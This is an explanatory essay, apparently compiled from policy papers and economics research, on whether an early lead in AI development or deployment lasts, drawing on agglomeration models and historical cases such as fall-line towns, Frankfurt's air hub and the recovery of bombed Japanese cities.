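# Does Early AI Deployment Give a Jurisdiction a Lasting Geopolitical Advantage?

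## What it would mean for an early lead to last

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a matter of rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China. A small number of companies, most of them in those two countries, train the most capable systems on specialised chips in large data centres. Businesses, armies and public offices then put the systems to work. Governments subsidise this activity, restrict exports of the chips, and argue over safety rules such as tests before release, duties to disclose risks, and licences. Part of the argument concerns time. Many officials and companies hold that a jurisdiction which builds and uses AI early will stay ahead of those that come later. (A jurisdiction is any territory that sets its own rules: a country, a bloc such as the European Union, or a state or province.)

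### The claim and why it matters

When the US government asked for advice on a national AI plan in early 2025, Google urged a "pro-innovation approach" that would help "ensure that America's lead endures". The government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes the Claude models, argues that an advantage in chips grows into "a durable lead in AI itself". In its account, more chips let a company run more experiments, which turn up more efficient methods, and AI systems do a growing share of the research on their own successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more guarded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He called it unclear whether a period in which only the United States and its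 allies had very powerful AI would last, and wrote only that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

The long-term effect of safety rules on a country's position depends heavily on whether early leads last. Suppose a testing requirement delays a country's AI industry by three months. If leads fade, the country is worse off for some years and then ends up about where it would have been anyway. If leads last, it is worse off in every later year. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) summarizes the policy that follows from believing leads last as "win first, tidy up later". He lists a durable lead as the first assumption the policy needs, and thinks it is false.

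Anthropic argues that if American and Chinese companies were nearly level, firms would feel pressure to skip safety checks and governments would hesitate to legislate. A large lead would give them time to be cautious. For that purpose, the lead would have to last only as long as the checks and legislation take.

The belief that an early lead will last also has effects whether or not it is true. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can.

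### Ahead in what?

A country can lead in AI in at least three ways. It can lead in frontier capability, meaning the quality of the best systems developed there. It can lead in deployment, meaning how far its factories, offices and public services use AI in production. And it can lead in hardware, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, treats these as separate gaps between a leading and a following bloc that can widen or close at different rates.

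American figures from 2025 show that a country's lead can differ widely between computing capacity, capability and use. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the White House's 2026 Economic Report of the President, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 74 percent, though the underlying data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the global total. The gaps in capability were much smaller. Seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the American frontier by 11 months. Use was spread even more widely. The United States accounted for 19 percent of ChatGPT's traffic, and Israel and Singapore used Claude most per head. These measures are crude, and traffic to one chatbot is weak evidence of use in production, but a large share of computing capacity does not prove a lead in use.

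The step from capability to deployment is the most disputed. Anthropic expects a state to field a new military capability "in weeks, not years" once a model has it. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, meaning those with uses across the whole economy, and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity, for example, changed armies slowly, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also points out that China has very large cloud computing providers, but its businesses have adopted the service at half the American rate. He allows that AI that improves itself might break the pattern, but expects firms and armies to take time to reorganise even then.

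If Ding is right about the pace of adoption, a lead in capability matters less than it seems. A rival one year behind at the frontier starts one year late on a process that takes ten or twenty years, and may finish first if its firms adopt AI faster. Anthropic concedes part of this when it counts domestic adoption as a separate front of the competition and warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use sooner.

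Conversely, two countries with equally good models may grow apart in income if one has far more chips to run them on. A short companion essay to Sytsma's study, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, makes this point by distinguishing convergence in frontier capability from convergence in economic outcomes. It responds to the many observers who concluded that China and the United States were converging after the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

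Income, in turn, differs from power over other states. Luxembourg has a higher income per person than the United States but no comparable means of coercion. Power depends on the total size of an economy, on armed forces and allies, and on control of things that others cannot do without. The United States already has some power of this last kind over Chinese AI companies through its restrictions on chip exports, whatever happens to relative incomes. A government must also decide to use its power. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a state of competition in which feedback widens an early lead until the follower can no longer restore balance. He defines it as a capacity for dominance, separate from any political intent to dominate.

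The most extreme form of lasting lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for one actor to achieve "complete world domination". Few statements about national AI leadership go that far. A country could be permanently richer than its rivals, or permanently better at making chips, and still fall well short of it.

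### Persistence, path dependence and lock-in

Persistence, path dependence and lock-in describe different things, though they are often treated as synonyms. Persistence means that a place keeps its position for a long time, for whatever reason. Path dependence means that an early event changed the long-run outcome. Lock-in means that rivals cannot undo the position through ordinary investment, imitation or policy.

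Persistence is by far the weakest of these, because a lead can persist without having been caused by an early start. A port on the only deep harbour of a coast may stay the leading port for three hundred years, but trade would have moved there eventually even if the first merchants had settled in the next bay. Similarly, a country with a large home market, strong universities and plentiful capital might lead in AI for decades because of those advantages. It could start late and still lead, so its long record at the top would not be evidence that a rule which slowed it for a year had done it lasting harm.

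Path dependence does not imply lock-in. An early start may have put an industry in one country when another would have served equally well. The second country may still be able to attract the industry with sustained subsidies or a better-run competitor, but has had no reason to pay for the move.

By these definitions, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to "lock in" by 2028 would not be locked in. In its paper, Anthropic calls for tighter export controls, more money for enforcement, and action against companies that copy American models by harvesting their outputs. It warns that Chinese companies will catch up without these measures. The lead may well persist, but it would do so because governments kept defending it. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage.

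### The simplest model of a lead

A single equation makes these distinctions exact. Let G be the natural logarithm of the leader's income divided by the follower's. Equal incomes give G = 0, and a 20 percent lead gives G = ln 1.2, or about 0.18. The yearly change in G is then the leader's growth rate minus the follower's. The simplest assumption is that this change is proportional to the gap itself:

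dG/dt = λG, and therefore G(t) = G(0) · e^(λt)

The gap growth rate, λ (lambda), is the yearly rate at which a lead grows by itself if λ is positive, or fades if λ is negative. A 20 percent lead develops as follows.

| λ | Lead at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 20% | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| +0.1 | 20% | 35% | 64% | 285% |

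At λ = −0.15, the gap halves about every four and a half years. At λ = 0, both economies grow at the same rate and the lead stays constant. In the bottom row, the leader must outgrow the follower by 1.8 percentage points a year at first, 5 points after ten years and more than 13 after twenty. Real gaps would probably not follow such a smooth curve for that long. Sytsma notes that a gap that would otherwise widen without limit can settle at a very large but finite size if the follower tries harder to catch up as it falls behind.

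The same formula gives the loss from a delay. Suppose a safety rule sets a country back by 1 percent of income relative to its rival. Ten years later, the loss is about 0.2 percent if λ is −0.15, still 1 percent if λ is zero, and about 2.7 percent if λ is +0.1. If income is otherwise level, the losses over all future years add up to less than 7 percent of one year's income in the first case but grow without limit in the other two, so a regulator who does not know the sign of λ does not know whether the total loss is moderate or unlimited.

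Persistence without path dependence needs one more term. Give the leader a standing advantage s, such as cheaper electricity or a larger home market, that adds a constant amount to its relative growth each year:

dG/dt = s + λG

With λ = −0.15 and s = 0.027, the gap settles at s/0.15 = 0.18, a 20 percent lead, no matter which country started ahead or by how much. An observer who saw only a steady 20 percent lead could not tell this case from λ = 0, where the lead comes entirely from the starting gap. The difference matters for policy because the effect of a temporary delay fades in the first case but is permanent in the second.

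Whether a lead locks in depends on what the follower can do about it. At λ = 0, ten years of growth 1.8 points faster than the leader's would wipe out a 20 percent lead, which is hard but within the reach of ordinary policy. At λ = +0.1, the same effort would barely stop the gap from widening. Suppose the follower can raise its annual growth rate by at most 3 points. It can still reverse the gap while G is below 0.3, a lead of 35 percent. If it does nothing, a 20 percent lead grows to that size in about five years, after which the follower can no longer close the gap. So a lead that is reversible at first may later become locked in, and when the rival responds matters as much as the size of the initial lead.

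The equation applies equally to gaps in capability, deployment or hardware. But people usually state a capability lead in months, and a lead that stays constant in months can still change in size. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that better methods and hardware were cutting the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold each year. At that pace, a company 12 months behind in technique pays four times as much for the same result. If progress sped up to sixteenfold a year, a company 12 months behind would pay sixteen times as much. So if progress speeds up, the United States could stay a year ahead while the gap widens, or its lead could shrink in months while the gap stays the same.

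Nobody has measured λ, the yearly rate at which a gap would grow or shrink on its own, for advanced AI. Sytsma instead estimates a range for each gap, mostly from older technologies. For hardware, he uses −0.37 to about −0.1, based on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. For deployment, he uses −0.36 to −0.09, based on the spread of smartphones. Both ranges are negative, so a lead in chips or deployment would halve within about two to eight years if nothing renewed it. The range for capability runs from −0.30, based on how quickly research and development results go out of date, to +0.50, which assumes that AI speeds up its own improvement and has no historical precedent. Even if each gap would shrink on its own, feedback between them could make them widen together.

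Whether an early lead lasts then depends on the sign of λ. Imitation, the movement of skilled staff and the falling cost of reaching a given level of ability all lower λ. Learning from use, reinvested profits, automated research and the gains that firms and workers get from being near one another may raise it. Economists have studied those gains from proximity since the nineteenth century, in industries including cutlery and cars.

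## Why industries cluster, and when clustering locks in

Firms in the same trade often set up close together, as carpet makers did in Dalton, Georgia, and computer firms did in Silicon Valley. Land and labour usually cost more in such a cluster, so the firms that stay must gain something from their neighbours. Economists call these gains agglomeration economies. They are the oldest reason to think an early lead could sustain itself, since each firm that joins a cluster makes it more attractive to the next. But most clusters eventually stop growing, and the theory gives fairly precise conditions under which a whole industry concentrates in one place.

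### Marshall's three sources

The English economist Alfred Marshall explained in 1890 why industries gather in particular places. *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography* (Krugman 1991) sums up his explanation as three advantages of clustering.

Industries cluster partly because neighbouring firms can share a pool of workers. A chip designer whose employer fails can find another job without moving house, and a company that wins a large order can hire designers quickly. Firms in a cluster can also share suppliers. A workshop that repairs a single kind of machine needs more customers than one isolated factory, and they must be nearby if it cannot serve them from a distance. Finally, knowledge spreads between neighbouring firms, so each produces more from the same inputs.

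These advantages have a limited range. Kerr and Kominers (2010), in *Agglomerative Forces and Cluster Shapes*, model firms that connect only with others within a certain distance, because contact is costly. These circles of contact overlap, so the cluster grows much larger than any one of them. Kerr and Kominers find this structure in the flows of technology and workers in and around Silicon Valley. Because these distances are small compared with a country, Marshall's advantages are better at explaining why one metropolitan area leads another than why the United States might lead China. They support a national lead only if the country's best clusters have no equal abroad.

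Crowding also has drawbacks. Rents rise because land is scarce, wages rise because firms compete for the same staff, and traffic gets worse. A firm that learns from rivals by hiring their employees can also lose knowledge to them when its own employees leave. A cluster stops growing when these drawbacks cancel out what the next firm would gain by joining.

A dense cluster does not prove that its firms benefit from one another. An industry with ten factories will be absent from at least forty of the fifty American states even if their locations are random. Ellison and Glaeser's *Geographic Concentration in U.S. Manufacturing Industries* therefore tests whether industries are more concentrated than random placement would produce. Their model also allows for natural advantages, which belong in the standing advantage s of the gap equation.

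### How early arrivals can decide the winner

*Silicon Valley Locational Clusters* (Arthur, 1989) uses a model to study when agglomeration economies produce a single dominant location. In the model, firms enter an industry one at a time, in random order, and each chooses a region. Firms differ in which region suits them, and each gains from the firms already there.

As an example of the model, suppose there are two regions, North and South, and each newcomer is equally likely to prefer either one. Locating in the preferred region is worth an extra $2.5 million a year, and each firm already in a region adds $1 million a year to what a newcomer earns there. Firms follow their preferences as long as neither region leads by more than two firms. Once North is three firms ahead, a firm that prefers South would gain $3 million from the extra firms in North and give up only $2.5 million, so it and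 every later firm choose North.

Chance determines which region first gets three firms ahead, and this takes nine arrivals on average. North's chance of winning starts at one in two. It rises to two in three if the first firm prefers North, and to five in six if the second does too. The first two firms can therefore largely determine where an industry of thousands ends up. A real advantage improves a region's odds but does not guarantee that it wins. If two-thirds of newcomers preferred North, South would still win one time in nine.

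Which region comes to dominate an industry can depend on the order in which firms arrive, a property called path dependence. Arthur proves that one region is certain to dominate if the gains from locating near other firms have no upper limit.

The result changes if the gains level off, for example if only the first five firms in a region add to a newcomer's earnings. North can still take over if it gets three firms ahead early on. But once both regions have three firms, a newcomer can gain at most $2 million more from the firms in the larger region than from those in the smaller, which is less than the $2.5 million that a preferred location is worth. From then on, firms follow their preferences and the industry divides about equally. If only the first two firms add to a newcomer's earnings, neither region can take over.

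| Firms that add to a newcomer's earnings | Chance that one region takes over | Chance that the regions share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0% |
| Only the first five in each region | 58% | 42% |
| Only the first two in each region | 0% | 100% |

Arthur shows more generally that a limit on how much firms gain from locating near one another makes it possible, but not certain, that locations will share an industry. Depending on the order in which firms arrive, either one location gets the whole industry or it splits as it would have if firms gained nothing from one another.

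In the example, all firms benefit equally from their neighbours and none ever moves. *How Industries Migrate When Agglomeration Economies Are Important* (1996) models firms that differ in how much they buy from local suppliers. Firms that buy little lose little by leaving for a better site. If suppliers follow them, the new site becomes good enough for firms that buy more, and the original site can lose a lead it gained by accident.

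### When one region takes all

Arthur assumes that firms benefit from being near one another. In his 1991 paper, Krugman derives such a benefit from scale economies, transport costs and the movement of workers. He asks why manufacturing as a whole might concentrate in one part of a country, the core, leaving the rest as an agricultural periphery.

The model has two identical regions. Farmers are split evenly between them and cannot move, while factory workers move to wherever their wages buy more. Everyone spends the same share of income, μ, on manufactured goods. Each product has a fixed cost, so it is cheaper to make it in one region and ship it to the other than to make it in both. To represent the cost of freight, the model assumes that only a fraction τ of each shipment arrives. If τ is 0.5, half of the shipment is lost, and if τ is 1, transport is free.

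Suppose some workers move from South to North. They spend their wages there, so northern firms have a larger local market and can pay more. Manufactured goods also become cheaper in North because fewer of them have to come from South. Both effects attract more workers. But northern firms now face more competition for northern farmers' business, while the firms that remain in South face little competition for southern farmers' business. This raises wages in South and draws workers back.

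To find out which forces are stronger, Krugman supposes that all manufacturing is already in North and asks whether a single firm could profitably open in South. The firm would have to pay higher wages, since its workers would import almost everything they buy, and its sales to North would bear the cost of freight. In return, it could supply the southern farmers without freight. Its sales, divided by the sales it would need to break even, come to

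ν = ½ · τ^(μσ) · [(1 + μ) · τ^(σ−1) + (1 − μ) · τ^(1−σ)]

Here σ measures how readily buyers switch between products. In this model, a low σ goes together with strong scale economies. If ν is above 1, firms leave and the concentration breaks up, but if it is below 1, no firm wants to leave first. With Krugman's example values, μ = 0.3 and σ = 4, the formula gives the following results.

| Fraction of a shipment that arrives (τ) | Sales of a lone firm in South, relative to break-even | Concentration in North |
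|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 125% | Breaks up |
| 0.58 | 100% | Threshold |
| 0.75 | 78% | Lasts |
| 0.99 | 98% | Lasts |

Krugman also calculates how real wages change as workers move. At τ = 0.5, workers spread evenly between the regions, and at τ = 0.75 they gather in one. So a modest fall in transport costs can turn an even spread into complete concentration. A larger share of spending on manufactures or stronger economies of scale can have the same effect. Krugman loosely illustrates this with the nineteenth-century United States, where industry gathered in a manufacturing belt as railways and mass production arrived.

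In the gap equation, λ changes sign at the threshold. Where λ is positive, manufacturing concentrates in whichever region has even a slight head start.

The model is a limited guide to competition between countries. Krugman points out that it does not explain where particular industries go. It also depends on workers moving freely. Most people will not or cannot move from China to the United States for a higher wage, so a head start in one country draws far fewer workers and customers from the other than a head start in one American state draws from another.

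### When expectations can overturn a lead

In both models, the past determines which centre wins because firms and workers respond to present conditions. Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, finds a problem with this assumption. People move gradually only because moving is costly. Someone who pays to move will care about earnings over many years, and those earnings depend on where everyone else goes. If enough people expect the smaller centre to win, it pays to move there early, and the expectation comes true.

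Krugman works this out for a country whose workers choose between two industries. In one of them, pay rises with the number of people employed there. In the long run, either everyone works in that industry or no one does. Expectations can decide between these outcomes only if

r² < 4βγ

where r is the interest rate, β is the rate at which pay rises with employment, and γ is the speed at which workers can change industries. A high interest rate makes people care less about the future. A low β means that other people's choices hardly affect one's pay, and a low γ keeps pay near its present level for a long time whatever people believe. In each of these cases, history decides. With an interest rate of 10 percent and β = 1, for instance, expectations can matter only if γ is above 0.0025. At 20 percent, γ would have to be four times as high.

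Even when the condition holds, expectations usually decide the outcome only if neither side is too far ahead. Krugman expects similar results for models of location such as Arthur's. A lead in assets that take years to build or move should therefore be less vulnerable to a change in expectations than a lead in assets that can move in months. This also means a government can gain by convincing investors that its cluster will win, even if the cluster has no other advantage.

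### How large the gains are

Economists usually express agglomeration economies as an elasticity, the percentage by which productivity rises when a place grows by 1 percent. *Persistence and path dependence* (Allen and Donaldson, 2022) gives 0.03 to 0.08 as the typical range in surveys of the research. At those values, doubling the size of a place raises its productivity by about 2 to 6 percent, and a tenfold increase raises it by about 7 to 20 percent.

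A 6 percent gain matters to a firm, but other differences between places can easily outweigh it. Such a gain would not keep a company in a city where wages were 20 percent higher for the same work.

AI start-ups also appear to cluster. *Technological agglomerations and the emergence of artificial intelligence start-up ecosystems in Europe*, by Vásquez, Sandulli and Gallego, identified 4,854 AI start-ups in seven countries between 2012 and 2021. Ten regions had more than 60 percent of them, and London alone had 1,155. New AI firms appeared more often in regions that already had many, but this effect weakened as the number of existing firms grew. In the ten largest hubs, the effect was weak at best, and new firms appeared more often where manufacturing and information technology made up a larger share of employment.

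This looks more like Arthur's case of limited gains than unlimited ones. But the study measures the number of new firms, not their productivity, and its data end a year before ChatGPT's release. Europe's borders and languages may also have kept London from attracting more of the continent's start-ups.

### Why modest gains need not lock in a lead

Even with agglomeration economies of this size, an economy may have only one long-run outcome, in which every place returns to the size its natural advantages support. Allen and Donaldson show why with a model in which people choose where to live by comparing wages and living conditions.

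Let a be the elasticity of a place's attractiveness with respect to its present population. At the top of the survey range, population raises productivity with an elasticity of 0.08. But more people also compete for the same housing, on which households spend about a third of their income, so attractiveness falls with an elasticity of roughly 0.33. Then a = 0.08 − 0.33 = −0.25. A town that doubles in size by chance becomes about 16 percent less attractive, and people leave.

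The accident would have no permanent effect if nothing else mattered. But a town that was large a generation ago still has its old houses, which keep rents down today. If all the houses survive, the elasticity of the town's attractiveness with respect to its population one generation earlier, h, is +0.33.

The model is certain to have a single long-run outcome if a + h is below zero. Here the sum is +0.08, so more than one long-run outcome is possible, depending on the geography, and a temporary event could have a permanent effect. Large natural differences between places may still rule this out. If the houses lasted only half as well, with h = 0.165, the sum would be negative and every temporary shock would eventually fade. The productivity gain is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how durable the investments are.

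In the model, if conditions elsewhere stay the same, the share of a population shock that survives one generation is θh / (1 − θa), where θ measures how strongly people respond to differences in attractiveness. With an estimate of 3.3 for θ, about 60 percent survives. A single town can therefore appear to be returning to its old size even in an economy with several possible long-run outcomes. A shock large enough to shift population across many towns at once also changes conditions elsewhere, and the economy may settle into a different pattern.

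Allen and Donaldson (2020), in *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, estimated a fuller version of the model with American data from 1800 to 2000. They paired places with similar populations in 1900, such as Buffalo and Cincinnati, and simulated a hundred histories in which they randomly swapped productivity within pairs in that year, leaving everything else unchanged. In the median place, a one-off shock that reduced the population by 10 percent in 1900 left the population about 4 percent smaller in 2000.

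That corresponds to a λ of about −0.01, which means the gap halves every seventy years. This is a far slower decline than Sytsma estimates for AI hardware. A gap can therefore last a century without a positive λ.

When Allen and Donaldson ran the simulations further into the future, the effects were permanent for much of the plausible range of their estimates and faded for the rest. The permanent effects could be large, and long-run national welfare differed by a factor of almost two across many of the alternative histories. These results depend on the model, and natural experiments such as the wartime bombing of cities provide a more direct test.

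### Which parts of AI need to be close together

The theory suggests looking at each input to AI separately, since some must be near one another and others can travel over a wire.

A trained AI model is a file, and its answers reach a customer abroad in seconds, which corresponds to a τ close to 1 in Krugman's model. At τ = 0.99, the industry stays concentrated in North, but a firm that left would fall only 2 percent short of breaking even, and a small subsidy would cover that gap. An industry whose products are this easy to deliver abroad could therefore stay in one country for decades without being locked in.

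If a leading country stops its companies from selling AI services to a rival, the rival's own companies get a protected market, just as high freight costs protect the southern firms in Krugman's model. A ban on chip exports also takes away something those companies need to produce at all.

Know-how is harder to send. In *Mysteries of the Region*, Brown and Duguid argue that the ways people work together explain clusters better than communications technology does. Silicon Valley grew up around the industry that built the Internet, even though, as they note, commentators have predicted for more than a century that better communications would end clusters. For AI, it matters how much of the skill of training a leading model is in published papers and code, and how much researchers learn only by working alongside people who have done it. This hands-on knowledge can still leave a country with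 the researchers, so visas and rules on changing employers affect how long a lead in it lasts.

Data centres have little reason to be in an AI cluster. The chips that train a model together need very fast connections, so it helps to put them near each other, but the researchers and customers can be thousands of miles away. Land, cheap electricity and quick permits matter more. These are standing advantages, which a country can also acquire late. Power lines and buildings last for decades, somewhat like the houses in Allen and Donaldson's model, but the chips lose much of their value within a few years.

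Companies that adapt AI for hospitals, factories or banks have a reason to be near those customers. This fits Vásquez and colleagues' finding that, among the largest European hubs, new AI firms appeared more often in regions with a large share of manufacturing jobs. A country with a strong industrial base could attract such companies even if the best models came from elsewhere.

Finally, the outcome in Arthur's model depends on how large a cluster gets before the gains from crowding level off. The United States and China each have many AI companies and a large pool of engineers. If the gains level off at a size both countries have already passed, neither can draw the industry away from the other through clustering alone, just as neither region in the example can take over once both have three firms.

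## Evidence that early locations persist

An early accident can determine where an industry settles, but in most models it doesn't have to. Economists study how often it does through natural experiments, which are events that gave a place an advantage or took one away for reasons unrelated to its long-term prospects. The most useful events are those that later ended. If the place keeps its changed position afterward, and is not just slow to return to the one it would otherwise have had, the outcome was path dependent.

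### Towns at the rapids

Many North American towns grew up where boats could go no further. Ocean-going ships could sail up the James River in Virginia only as far as its falls. Tobacco growers further inland sent their crop downriver in small boats, which had to unload at the same place. Traders and then bankers settled there, and the settlement became Richmond. Carrying boats or cargo around such an obstacle is called portage. Canals, locks and railways made portage unnecessary in the nineteenth century.

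*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) traces what happened to these towns afterwards, concentrating on the fall line, where the rivers of the American South-East drop to the coastal plain. The land changes only gradually there, so the point where a river crosses the line differs from its surroundings mainly in having rapids. The work of moving cargo past the rapids largely disappeared. The average fall-line county's share of water-transport jobs along its river fell from 13.1 percent in 1880 to 2.6 percent in 1930.

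The towns remained, and in 2000, counties within 15 miles of where a river crosses the fall line were about two and a half times as densely populated as otherwise similar counties in the same river basins. Rivers that drain a larger area above the falls once brought more farmers to market, and a 10 percent larger drainage area is associated with about 4 percent higher population density at the crossing today. Augusta, Georgia, is roughly ten times the size of Louisville, Georgia, which was briefly the state capital but is on a river that drains a much smaller area upstream. The Mississippi is so large that no rapids form where it crosses the fall line, and it has no city at that point.

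Bleakley and Lin found no evidence that the portage towns are slowly declining. In Allen and Donaldson's model, old houses can keep people in a place long after its original advantage has gone. If that explained why the portage towns have lasted, they should be losing ground to other places and should have an unusual amount of old, cheap housing. Instead, the ratio of density at the crossings to density elsewhere was almost 60 percent higher in the late twentieth century than before 1870. From about 1930, the portage towns grew as fast as other places that had been equally dense. In 1990, fewer than 15 percent of their houses were over 50 years old, compared with 20 percent elsewhere, and housing cost about the same as in other places of similar density.

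Bleakley and Lin favor the explanation that many sites would have served equally well for a city, and portage determined which one people chose. Later generations settled where others already lived. Bleakley and Lin do not regard their findings as direct proof that a site had more than one possible long-run outcome, since nobody can observe the same site with and without its history. Some durable asset they did not measure might also be keeping the towns where they are.

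Richmond kept its population after it lost the work of moving cargo from riverboats to ships. Coal that had once changed vessels there went straight to the coast by rail. Tobacco still came to Richmond because the town was already a centre for trading and processing it. A town can therefore stay large after losing the activity it grew up on, so its survival does not show that an early lead in one industry lasts.

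### An air hub that did not move back

Before the Second World War, Germany's air hub, the airport where most passengers changed planes, was in Berlin. After the war, West Berlin became an enclave inside East Germany, and the hub moved to Frankfurt. Germany reunified in 1990 and made Berlin its capital again, but the hub stayed in Frankfurt. *History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2011) uses division and reunification as a test and concludes that geography alone does not determine where an industry locates.

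A hub's usefulness grows faster than its number of routes. If airlines fly from an airport to n cities, passengers can travel between n(n − 1)/2 pairs of those cities with one change of plane. There are 1,225 pairs for 50 cities and 4,950 for 100, so doubling the number of routes roughly quadruples the number of connections. An airline that moved a few routes to Berlin would have given up most of its connections. Building a second set of runways and terminals is also expensive. Hubs are close to Arthur's case in which the gains from joining others have no upper limit.

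Still, this is one hub in one country, and Germany's economic geography in 1990 differed from that of 1938. Banks and industrial companies had left Berlin for the west during the four decades of division, and many of their customers were there too. Frankfurt may have been a better site for a hub in 1990 than it was before the war, in which case part of its lead came from conditions at the time rather than from already having the hub.

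### When temporary support ends

In 1933, the United States created the Tennessee Valley Authority, which built dams and other infrastructure in a poor part of the South. Politicians proposed similar authorities for other regions, but Congress never approved them. Kline and Moretti (2014), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, compared the Tennessee Valley with those regions. They found that farm employment in the valley rose and then fell back once the subsidies ended, while manufacturing employment continued to grow relative to the comparison regions well after the federal money had stopped.

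Agglomeration economies would explain the contrast between manufacturing and farming, since factories can share workers and suppliers while a farm gains little from having another farm next door. But the dams that taxpayers had paid for went on producing electricity after the subsidies ended, so some of the lasting gain in manufacturing may have come from that electricity instead. Manufacturing may also have been adjusting slowly towards the only level it could have reached in the long run.

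Kline and Moretti also estimated the programme's effect on the whole country. The infrastructure raised national manufacturing productivity enough to justify its cost, but the agglomeration gains in the valley came with equal losses elsewhere. A factory that settles in Tennessee makes its new neighbours more productive, while the region it might have gone to has one factory fewer. A national government gains nothing overall from such a shift, but if the two regions belonged to rival countries, each government would care which one got the factory.

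French cotton spinning is a closer parallel to competition between countries. Around 1800, Britain led the world in mechanised cotton spinning. The Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815 disrupted British trade with the French Empire, which protected some regions of the empire from British competition much more than others, for reasons unrelated to their own industry. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) found that the better-protected regions added more mechanised spinning capacity, and that regions with more capacity still did more mechanised spinning in the long run.

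In an earlier abstract, which the think tank Equitable Growth republished, Juhász reports that firms in French regions with more post-war capacity were more productive 30 years later, and that French exports of cotton goods rose substantially after the peace. Another early version, Juhász (2014), shows that France and Belgium, both in the empire before 1815, still had larger spinning industries in 1850 than the continental countries that had gone without protection.

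So a temporary event had effects that lasted for decades, but it helped followers build an industry in which Britain had a long head start, which shows that Britain's lead was not locked in. The wider benefit to the French regions was also temporary. Those with more spinning capacity had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, "but not later".

Juhász is cautious about applying this to the present. She told the American Economic Association that companies now move technology and people around the world much more easily, so countries may catch up faster. She also said that the argument for protecting a young industry applies only to countries behind the technological frontier. If so, cutting a rival off from American AI services is more likely to help the rival's companies learn than to help American companies stay ahead.

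During the Second World War, the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development funded research at the technological frontier, including work on radar and other military technologies. It was one of the country's largest ever public investments in applied research. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) traced the inventions the office funded and found that the programme set off technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, which they attribute mainly to agglomeration and self-reinforcing growth. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the fields the office had supported.

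The effect of the office's support is harder to isolate than the effect in the German case. The office needed results before the war ended, so it had good reason to choose places with strong laboratories, and some of those places would probably have done well anyway. The Cold War also brought more military research money, so support did not fully end when the office closed.

### Cities that grew back

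Wartime bombing had almost no lasting effect on the relative sizes of Japanese cities. American bombers attacked 66 of them in the Second World War, most heavily in its last five months, destroying almost half the buildings in those cities and killing 300,000 people. Some cities lost as much as half their population to death and flight, while others, including Kyoto, were almost undamaged. If cities owed their size mainly to the people and firms already there, the worst-hit cities should have become permanently less attractive, and the spared ones should have grown in their place.

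In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein tested whether wartime bombing permanently changed the relative sizes of 303 cities. They used deaths and destroyed buildings per head to isolate the part of each city's wartime growth or decline caused by bombing, then measured how much of it the city later reversed. Zero recovery would mean the damage was permanent, and 100 percent would mean the city had regained its former share of the population.

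| Recovery period | Adjusted for growth before the war | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1960 | No | 105% |
| 1947–1960 | Yes | 76% |
| 1947–1965 | Yes | 103% |

Even the lowest of these figures corresponds to a λ of about −0.11, so the gap halved roughly every six years. That is about ten times as fast as the fading in Allen and Donaldson's simulations of the United States.

Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by between 55 and 96 percent from 1947 to 1960, but Davis and Weinstein attribute less than one percentage point of that growth to reconstruction spending. Returning refugees explain more of the recovery. In the cities with casualties, deaths averaged only about 1 percent of the population, so most people who had left were alive to return. But the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21 percent of Hiroshima's population and 8.5 percent of Nagasaki's, and fear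 of radiation gave outsiders a reason to stay away. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer.

Geography might determine a city's size without determining its industries. A good harbour attracts people, but it does not determine whether they make machinery or textiles. Davis and Weinstein (2008), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, therefore studied eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities. If an industry had several possible long-run locations, a city should regain it after a small loss but not after a loss beyond some threshold. They found no evidence of such thresholds, and cities typically regained the particular industries they had before. The test assumes that the threshold is the same percentage loss in every city and industry, so it could miss thresholds that vary.

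The Japanese cities were highly persistent, which is evidence against path dependence. If a city is large only because it was large the year before, a disaster that halves its population should leave it permanently smaller. These cities lost buildings, factories and people but recovered, most likely because they had advantages that bombs could not remove, such as a coast, a river or a plain in a mountainous country.

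The longer history of Japan fits this explanation. Davis and Weinstein ranked Japanese regions by population density and found that the 1998 ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking for 1600 and 0.71 with the ranking for 725, when almost everyone farmed and agglomeration economies can hardly have mattered. Industry widened the differences between regions, and the five largest regions' share of the population rose from 25 percent in 1920 to 41 percent in 1998. Davis and Weinstein infer that geography largely determines which regions are ahead, while agglomeration helps determine how far ahead they are. In the gap equation, such regions have a standing advantage s and a negative λ, so a temporary delay does no permanent harm.

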